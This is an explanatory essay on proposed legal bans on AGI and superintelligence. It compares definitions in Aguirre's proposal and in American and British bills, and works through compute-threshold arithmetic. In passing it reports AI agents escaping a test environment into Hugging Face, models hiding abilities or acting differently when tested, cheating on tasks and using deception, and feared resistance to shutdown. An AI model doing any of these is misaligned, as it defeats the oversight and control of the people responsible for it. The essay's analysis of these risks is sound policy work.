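# Whether a hard line against general AI will be drawn by the safety community and by states

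## What a line between tool AI and general AI means

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban one class of artificial intelligence (AI) and leave the rest legal. Companies could still build AI that predicts protein structures, but nobody could build AI able to run a company or a research laboratory without human help. The ban would apply to every developer in every country, and no government could cite a rival's lead as a reason to waive it.

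One detailed version of the line comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asked governments to block AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and as capable as top human experts, and to encourage AI that falls short of that. A table in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the essay's chapter on definitions, lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, as narrow AI, meaning AI trained for one task or family of tasks. Near the other end, the table lists a system that could run a company and do original research without oversight. Aguirre knew of no existing example of such a system. Most of the AI that people now argue about lies between the two, so the terms need some care.

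### The terms

Tool AI does bounded tasks under human direction. It can be very capable and broad, but it does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so the category is wider than narrow AI. Aguirre's examples include advanced coding assistants, research tools, data-analysis platforms and even some agents, if they stay narrow and controllable. In an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, he said that most AI systems of the time "sit there until you ask them to do something".

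An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Given a program that crashes, a chatbot suggests a cause, while an agent reads the code, runs the program, edits it and tries again until the crash stops. This autonomy alone does not put a system on the forbidden side of the line, because an agent that can only repair software has little generality.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work and can act on its own. The term became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who disliked what they saw as a narrowing of their field to projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. People have never agreed on what a system must do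 to count as AGI. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI risk, some people already apply the term to Gato, a single model that can do many different tasks, though most reserve it for general competence at human level or above. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance, generality and autonomy instead of setting a single threshold. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on leaked documents in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft defined AGI commercially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

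These differences in wording change what a prohibition would cover. Aguirre distinguishes a weak sense of AGI (average human level over a broad range of tasks) from a full sense (top expert level at essentially everything, unaided), which he notes no human meets. His examples of the weak sense are language models that the public could already use when he wrote. A ban on weak AGI would have outlawed products on sale in 2025, but no system that existed then would have fallen under a ban on full AGI.

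Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people across most domains. Aguirre suggests picturing it, at minimum, as many AGIs that each perform well above the best human expert, run at a hundred times human speed, and coordinate closely.

### Four kinds of rule

People who talk about "drawing a line" on AI may mean any of four rules. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model that it expects to do months of unsupervised research.

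A hard line forbids the project if the model would belong to the prohibited class, no matter who runs the laboratory or how far a competitor has got. The laboratory's protein work is unaffected. A temporary pause stops advanced development more broadly, perhaps including models nowhere near the prohibited class, until some event, such as the opening of a regulator, ends it. Pacing lets the laboratory build the model, but later or in smaller steps. A red line on behaviour lets the laboratory build a model as general as it likes, so long as the model does not do certain things, such as copying itself to other computers without permission.

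Actual proposals mix these. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took up pacing in June 2026. It wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The campaign group ControlAI has asked the British government for red lines on unauthorised replication, breaking out of a computing environment, and autonomous self-improvement.

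That last behaviour, recursive self-improvement, has drawn particular attention. It means that AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. This red line applies to an activity, so a company could respect it and still build a very general system by older methods. It also requires a definition of which work is prohibited, because AI companies already use AI in their ordinary work. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

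A hard line can be temporary, so permanence does not cleanly separate it from a pause. Aguirre's campaign website, Keep the Future Human, proposes a ban on building such systems that lasts until people can guarantee the systems are secure. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a British supporter of prohibition, asks for a ban "for the foreseeable future". The hard line and the pause differ in what ends them. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends once an agency is running with its rules and review procedures in place, while Aguirre's prohibition ends when someone has solved a scientific problem, and nobody can say when that will be.

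Politicians also use the phrase in a looser sense than any of the four. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must draw "a line in the sand" and agree that humans always retain control over AI. His proposed guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, cover the ability to step in when AI goes wrong, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit. They would put conditions on developers but would not make any class of system illegal.

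### Superintelligence or AGI

Most of the prohibitions now proposed, including the bills in Washington and London, target superintelligence. Aguirre wants to draw the line earlier, at AGI.

Governments and companies would give up less under a ban on superintelligence than under a ban on general AI, at least at first, because nobody yet sells superintelligence. But a company could still build an AI that does a professional's entire job. The ban would therefore leave unaddressed much of what worries Aguirre, who fears mass automation and the concentration of power in a few firms even if the systems obey their owners perfectly.

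It also matters how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence would last. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) describes the concern that an AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance could become increasingly hard to control. An AGI can by definition do most cognitive work, and AI research is cognitive work. Aguirre therefore places the critical threshold where AI systems are as competent at AI research as the people who now do it, and he expects a runaway past that point. If he is right, a law that permits AGI and forbids superintelligence has to quickly stop the owners of an AGI from using it for AI research, its most obvious use. If progress beyond AGI is slow, a line at superintelligence leaves time to react and keeps more of the benefits.

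A line at AGI has the opposite problem, because existing products may already cross it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model named Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Aguirre's full definition sets a far higher bar.

A proposal's name also doesn't settle where its line falls. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most writers use "AGI" for systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, so a bill against superintelligence may in practice cover systems well below it.

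### Why some want a prohibition and others do not

Proponents mainly fear a loss of control. Aguirre argues that people cannot control a system that is more capable than they are and that they can neither understand nor predict. The sponsor of the British bill writes in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. In the sponsor's view, it would then endanger the country that built it as much as any other, so that country would gain nothing by winning the race.

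They also hold that no one can tell in advance which step is the last safe one. An OpenAI researcher makes this case in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to observe them when the models believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects that models will then seem aligned, meaning that they appear to want what their developers want, whether or not they are, and concludes that pacing alone will not adequately limit the long-term risk. This inference is reasonable if the premise holds, since going slowly helps only when tests along the way can still reveal problems. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for testing advanced models, was more guarded. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,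 calls for global action*, it found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Opponents answer that a prohibition would give up large benefits. Supporters of AGI expect it to solve scientific problems, cure diseases and take over drudgery; Aguirre replies that tools can deliver most of what people want from it. Opponents also object that a country that stops alone gives up its lead while someone else builds the dangerous system anyway. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), US President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

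### Where systems stood in late 2026

How urgent a line is depends on how far existing systems are from the forbidden class. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that an AI can finish by itself. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they called the 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours.

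On the original chart, which Bloom and colleagues published in March 2025, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have doubled it about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November, covered longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

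Figures from inside the companies show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At Anthropic, Claude did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the AI Security Institute's letter as reported by Inc. Russia (2026). Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

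These numbers warrant some caution because the developers produced most of them, and outsiders have only partly succeeded in checking them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The meaning of the trend is also disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter pieces of real work than the famous charts imply. OpenAI's October figures support him on the current level of ability, since its agents failed slightly more often than they succeeded at half a day's research. The figures support him less on the rate of progress, because success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Naam uses a stricter standard,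 80% success, and finds much slower growth between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

On either reading, the best agents of late 2026 could do far more than a tool like AlphaFold but could not yet run a laboratory unaided. They could already cause trouble that their developers had not intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in a supposedly secure environment broke out of it and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

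## How the line could be worded

A prohibition needs a definition that a regulator or a court can apply to a particular system. Drafters have tried defining a forbidden system by the combination of properties it has, by how its performance compares with people's, and by the harm it could do. The same system could be banned under one of these definitions and allowed under another.

### By properties

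Aguirre defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system can act without a person directing it. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is how well it does cognitive work. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre prefers this definition to the usual phrase "human-level AI", which doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and doesn't account for the tasks at which machines already beat everyone.

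Aguirre considers any two of the properties tolerable together, because people can still control a system that lacks the third. If an AI has expert knowledge of every subject but little autonomy, a person still decides whether to act on its advice. AI drone racers fly better than any human, but they can only race. A system that works alone on all sorts of tasks but isn't very good at them makes mistakes that people can spot and correct. He thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that an AI with the same combination would let companies replace them wholesale.

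He would still regulate the systems he would tolerate, with more oversight for riskier ones. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they weren't careless, while developers of more limited systems would be shielded from it. He also wants caps on computing power, which regulators could measure far more easily than any of the properties.

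A developer can escape this definition by falling short on a single property. Suppose a company has a system that outperforms top experts in every field and could work alone for months, but the company requires an employee to approve the system's plan each morning. The company can argue that the system's autonomy is low, even if the employee approves every plan without reading it.

A similar combination already appears in an American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work by itself for long stretches in open-ended settings, perform at least as well as people in most domains, and perhaps alter itself to escape human control.

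### By capability

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compares a system's performance with that of people. The sponsors changed how they described this comparison during September 2026.

An early summary by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar covered AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The 3 September announcement from Sanders's office referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". When the two introduced the bill on 23 September, their new release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

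The 23 September wording is the better guide to the bill as introduced. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* both describe a ban on AI that outperforms people. But a press release only paraphrases a bill, and a court would apply the definitions in the bill itself (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), which may be tighter or looser.

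The two wordings can classify the same model differently. Suppose a regulator divides cognitive work into 100 domains, and a model equals people in 50, beats them in 30 and falls short in 20. The model matches or exceeds people in 80 domains, which is surely a broad range, so the early summary's wording covers it. It exceeds them in only 30 domains, which is not most of them, so the later release's wording does not cover it on that test.

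A 2025 defence bill from other lawmakers also defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. By dropping "match", the ban's sponsors appear to have moved their main definition from roughly AGI to something above it. That would make the ban harder to apply to products already on sale.

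The release also omits the phrase about easy modification. Without it, a developer could disable some of a model's abilities and argue that the product as sold is legal, even if a customer could restore them in an afternoon.

Neither description specifies which people the regulator should compare the machine to. A model might know more law and medicine than the average adult, yet be worse at law than a competent lawyer and worse at medicine than a competent doctor. The Future of Life Institute's petition for a halt to superintelligence, as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, sets the bar at AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". At the other extreme, Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that existing AI is already superintelligent, although it is still worse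 than people at some things. The article points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet nobody concludes that humans lack real intelligence.

The American bill also covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how it compares with people on ordinary tasks. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" too, which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

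The ban on precursors could affect present systems more than the main definition does. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* mentions a disclosed case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. If any capacity to deceive counts as a precursor, the bill covers models far below superintelligence. Casar has said he does not want to pause all AI and hopes it will bring medical breakthroughs, so he presumably has a narrower meaning in mind, which the statute would have to state.

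### By effect

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill identifies the systems it covers by the damage they could do, not by comparing them with humans. It covers an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as Out-Law quotes it. *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI, defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. Many spam filters would meet that definition, so only the damage clause separates forbidden systems from legal ones.

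This wording directly addresses what its supporters fear and does not restrict ordinary scientific software. It also draws the boundary in a different place from the other two. An AI that did every office job in Britain would be legal as long as it could not overcome the authorities, but a program that could only disable police and military networks might be illegal, even though it lacks the generality that Aguirre's definition requires.

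Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the bill, told parliament that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool. The definition depends only on what a system can do and does not require it to improve itself, copy itself or resist shutdown. It would therefore also cover a perfectly obedient AI that could help its owner carry out a coup.

Small changes to this kind of definition can greatly affect which systems it covers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents a separate proposal that defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, this definition requires a system to be capable of all three. Under the bill, the ability to circumvent the authorities is enough if it could lead to serious damage.

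The British bill also restricts "precursors", which Mondaq (2026) describes as resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence. In the American bill, precursors are things a system can already do. The British government could therefore, in principle, restrict an input before anyone trained a model with it.

### The objection to banning an outcome

In Stress Testing Reality's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticises proposals that define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a regulator could apply such a rule only after the harm had happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

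Ordinary law can tolerate vague terms because its mistakes, such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter, are tragic for the people involved but don't threaten civilisation. Hernandez does not think a ban on AGI has the same margin for error. She expects companies to exploit vague wording as multinationals exploit tax law, obeying the letter while defeating most of the purpose. She also fears that legislators will copy the European Union's AI Act. Its Article 5 keeps certain harmful systems off the market, but a company may still build them internally, and the main penalty is a fine.

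Hernandez's objection applies only partly to the British bill. The bill covers systems that *can* cause serious damage, so in law a prosecutor need not wait for the damage. But that capability would be hard to prove, because nobody can safely let an AI try to overcome the state to find out whether it would succeed, and a developer could easily find experts who doubt it. Prosecutors might therefore have no convincing case until something had gone badly wrong. The bill's restrictions on inputs address her objection better than its definition does, because they apply earlier.

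Hernandez proposes banning the capabilities that make a catastrophe possible. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium rather than trying to outlaw "whatever weapons might end humanity". For AI, she suggests thresholds for autonomy and for a demonstrable ability to replicate, deceive or seize resources. A developer whose system crossed one would be liable even if the system had harmed nobody. Similarly, European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen its data.

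A reader who works in Tokyo replied to Stress Testing Reality that vague rules can be stricter than precise ones. In the reader's experience, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules vague, decides when a company has broken the spirit of the law, and is far more likely than Western authorities to punish companies that go right up to the line. The reader accepts that this discretion could invite corruption, but credits the authority's professionalism with preventing it. A new AI regulator would have to earn a similar reputation for professionalism while supervising some of the richest companies in the world.

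Precise rules can also miss their purpose. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed models and features, including magazines holding more than ten rounds, but left more powerful hunting rifles legal. A list of AI capabilities could fail in the same way if it named the wrong ones.

### Measuring precursor capabilities

An AI capability does not exist until training has produced it, and Hernandez offers no method for measuring one sooner. Plutonium is easier to police because an inspector can weigh it before anyone builds a bomb with it.

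A regulator could rely on forecasts. According to Roll Call, the American bill would require companies to submit plans to the new AI department before they start development. Another reader of Hernandez's post describes a proposal to ban the training of any model that its developers expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Developers can estimate an exam score from the results of smaller models, but it is much less clear what they would use to predict how well a model can deceive its testers.

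The alternative is to test during training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a regulator could have each copy examined. Some capabilities can be measured this way before training ends, but if a test finds the forbidden ability, the company already has a model with it. Sanders and Casar seem to expect this, since their agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Tests on a half-trained model can also miss abilities that appear later, when the developer trains it further or gives it new tools.

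All of these tests lose value if a model behaves differently when it is being watched. A successful demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but a model may have the ability and still fail the test. The AI Security Institute has studied models that "cheat" by going outside the task or breaking its rules. Mondaq reports that the institute's research suggests more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. This supports the worry only indirectly, since breaking the rules of a task is different from hiding an ability. The warning in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* about models that notice tests is more direct, but it is one researcher's judgment.

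Deception is especially hard to ban based on test results, because the models that are best at it are also the best able to hide it during testing.

The remedy therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that a model has a forbidden capability, a model that hides it stays legal. Requiring the developer to show that the capability is absent may stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, because nobody knows how to prove this for the most advanced systems. Legislators could compromise by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level, which leaves a margin for what tests miss but forbids some useful products. The American bill puts part of the burden on developers, who would need the department's approval after building a model and before releasing it to the public.

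### One agent under each wording

The table applies each definition to an agent built on OpenAI's model Astra. The answers are judgments based on public evidence, since no court or regulator has ruled on any of these wordings.

| Wording | Would it cover the agent? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three properties | Probably not | The agent is general and often expert, but OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of four to eight hours, so its autonomy is well below a top human's |
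| American bill, early September summary | Probably | Matching people across a broad range is enough, and so is being easy to modify until it does |
| American bill, 23 September release | Unclear | Whether it beats people in most domains, and which people |
| American bill, ban on precursors | Probably, if read literally | Whether any capacity to deceive humans counts |
| British bill | Probably not | Whether it could overcome the authorities and seriously damage national security |

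The British answer is the less certain of the two marked "probably not". The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, found that current systems could not evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans or resist shutdown well enough to cause a loss of control. That report came out months before Astra. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July defeated only a private company's security, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the same skills would work against public authorities.

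Noahpinion considers today's AI superintelligent, but bets that it could take control of the Earth only if it also had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for producing more AI. Someone with that view could want the agent banned under the American release and accept that it is legal under the British bill.

Regulators would get some warning before one of the agent's successors met Aguirre's definition, because evaluators can track the length of the tasks an AI can complete without help. But a successor could become illegal under the British definition without its developer or the government knowing.

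## Computing power as the measurable limit

Drafters who want a limit that a regulator can check in advance usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform to train a model. A developer must reserve chips and budget for electricity before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many FLOP the run will use. The finished model's abilities are much harder to forecast.

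Large-scale compute is also scarce, and Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium. Anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost, but only ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC produces the vast majority of the chips that matter for AI. A limit on compute could therefore depend on the cooperation of a few firms.

Training compute separates some tools from general systems quite well. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4, released in 2023. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20, a hundred-thousandth as much, which is below every limit discussed here.

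### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for training a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

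The number of chips needed for a training run follows from the total computation. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so 10,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days.

### The proposed limits

Aguirre would cap both the total compute behind any model's output and the speed at which a system runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier draft treaty. Sanders and Casar's bill also contains a compute figure, according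 to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the separate American testing bill of 2025, which Legisletter summarises.

| Proposal | Limit | What happens at or above it | Time to reach it on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP in total | Prohibited | 7.9 years |
| | 10^20 FLOP per second when running | Prohibited | – |
| | 10^25 FLOP in total, or 10^18 FLOP per second | Developer must report | 29 days (for the total) |
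| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 2.9 days |
| | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
| 2023 treaty (Miotti) | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 2.9 days |
| | 10^21 FLOP | Regulated | 4 minutes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (The Standard) | 10^25 operations | Paused until the new department has staff and rules | 29 days |
| 2025 testing bill (Legisletter) | 10^26 operations | Mandatory federal testing | 289 days |

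The strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand in the compute they allow, mainly because they are meant to stop different things. Aguirre aims his cap at superintelligence, and when he wrote in March 2025, it was higher than the compute of any existing model. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and accepts that a cap will probably not prevent a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. For AGI, where he most wants a line, he relies on liability and licensing instead.

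Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Some existing models exceed it. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both, but nobody would be allowed to train equally capable models by the same methods.

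The American figure is half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model the public had been using for more than three years when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. The figure triggers the pause, while the permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so exceeding the figure does not make GPT-4 illegal. The Standard reports that during the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Read literally, that would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault. DeepSeek-R1 reasons far better than the original GPT-4 did, but it would fall outside the pause if Scher and colleagues' estimate is right.

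The unit of computing power also needs a careful definition. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because chips process them faster. Read literally, the definition would exclude much of a modern training run. The American bill avoids this problem by covering "integer or floating-point operations", but it counts a very low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one.

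### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take one twenty-seventh as much in three years, or about 3.7 × 10^23. On the same trend, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026, which is below even the prohibitions set at 10^24.

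Aguirre cites a different rate for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year. Progress may also have accelerated. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR was measuring overall improvement at one company, not the efficiency of training. But if efficiency also began to improve at twice the old pace, it would triple every six months and increase ninefold in a year.

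| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after three years for what now takes 10^25 FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (image recognition) | 6.4 × 10^23 | 44 hours |
| 3 times (language models) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 26 hours |
| 9 times (if the pace doubled) | 1.4 × 10^22 | 57 minutes |

The results for the two historical rates differ by less than a factor of two. The result for the ninefold case is 27 times lower than for the threefold case. In the ninefold case, the computing power needed for a capability that now takes a month on 10,000 chips would fall almost to the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

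Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could see and respond to a limit weakening steadily, but a single discovery of that size could undermine the limit with little warning.

The MIRI draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years they could produce a model of the same capability in 67 days. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of hardware performance fell by about 30% a year.

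### What the count misses

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, software scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The formula above leaves this stage out. A regulator can add the missing operations if the rule specifies whether to count failed attempts as well as the adjustments to the model. A harder problem is that a FLOP used in reinforcement learning may add more skill at long, independent tasks than a FLOP used in learning from text.

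The rule must also specify whether the count restarts when a developer trains an existing model further. Suppose a company takes a model as large as GPT-4, trained before the prohibition, and gives it another 5 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The new training alone is half of MIRI's limit, but the total is more than twenty times the limit. The American pause deals with this by covering any modification of a system above its threshold.

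Aguirre expects that developers under a cap might use half of their compute for general training and the rest to make the model exceptionally good at a narrower range of work. He presents this as an advantage, since it would produce superhuman specialists with only near-human general ability. This is reassuring if the speciality is chemistry, but less so if a company chooses AI research.

A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a model uses once it is running. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of the computation needed to train on one. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, work through a problem at length before they answer, so an owner can get better results from the same trained model by letting it run for longer. Scher and colleagues treat this as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on large training runs. They say their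 proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments delayed.

Aguirre's speed cap is meant to limit the running of models. It covers a whole system of connected networks, so a developer cannot avoid it by dividing the work among copies. But the cap, 10^20 FLOP per second, is high. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the cap allows 500 million tokens per second, enough for ten million copies each writing 50 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone can read. If each copy could do the work of a competent researcher, the cap would allow a larger research staff than any company has ever had. Aguirre describes the number as a starting point that regulators could adjust.

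In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of another model's output takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below a prohibition at 10^24, yet the small model may gain much of the larger one's skill at the tasks it has copied. Aguirre notes that developers already do this to save on running costs. His cap on the total compute behind a model's output could be read to include the larger model's training, but a regulator would then have to find out which models' answers each model was trained on, including answers bought through an ordinary subscription. Distillation mostly helps others catch up with little compute. It is less useful for surpassing the best existing model, because somebody has to train the large model first.

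Splitting a training run across several sites does not change its total computation, so the legal limit still applies, but inspecting any one site would not reveal the whole run. In the MIRI draft's terms, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 chips, and someone could house those in 63 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. At present this would work badly because, as Aguirre explains, the chips that train a large model need very fast connections between them. Methods that let distant sites exchange results less often would make splitting a run more practical.

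### Lower limits and restrictions on research

All the drafters expect their compute thresholds to change. Miotti's treaty requires the parties to meet at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold, and states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The American bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually. Scher and colleagues would allow changes during and after negotiations.

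Lowering the limit keeps the permitted level of capability roughly constant, but it brings more and more people under the rule. If the 10^24 prohibition fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which a single H100 could reach by running for a year. Scher and colleagues value sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, which a small business or a university department could afford. They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

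If the compute limit kept falling at the same rate, it would also reach narrow tools, dropping to AlphaFold's level in about eight years. Scher and colleagues exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but an inspector would have to decide whether a system is narrow, and the compute limit was attractive because it avoided that sort of judgment.

The regulator would also have to know how fast to lower the limit, which is hard to estimate because companies keep many of their training methods secret. If it assumed that these methods become three times more efficient each year and the true figure was nine, the limit would be 27 times too high after three years. A regulator with the power to adjust the limit could also raise it, and developers would have good reason to lobby for that.

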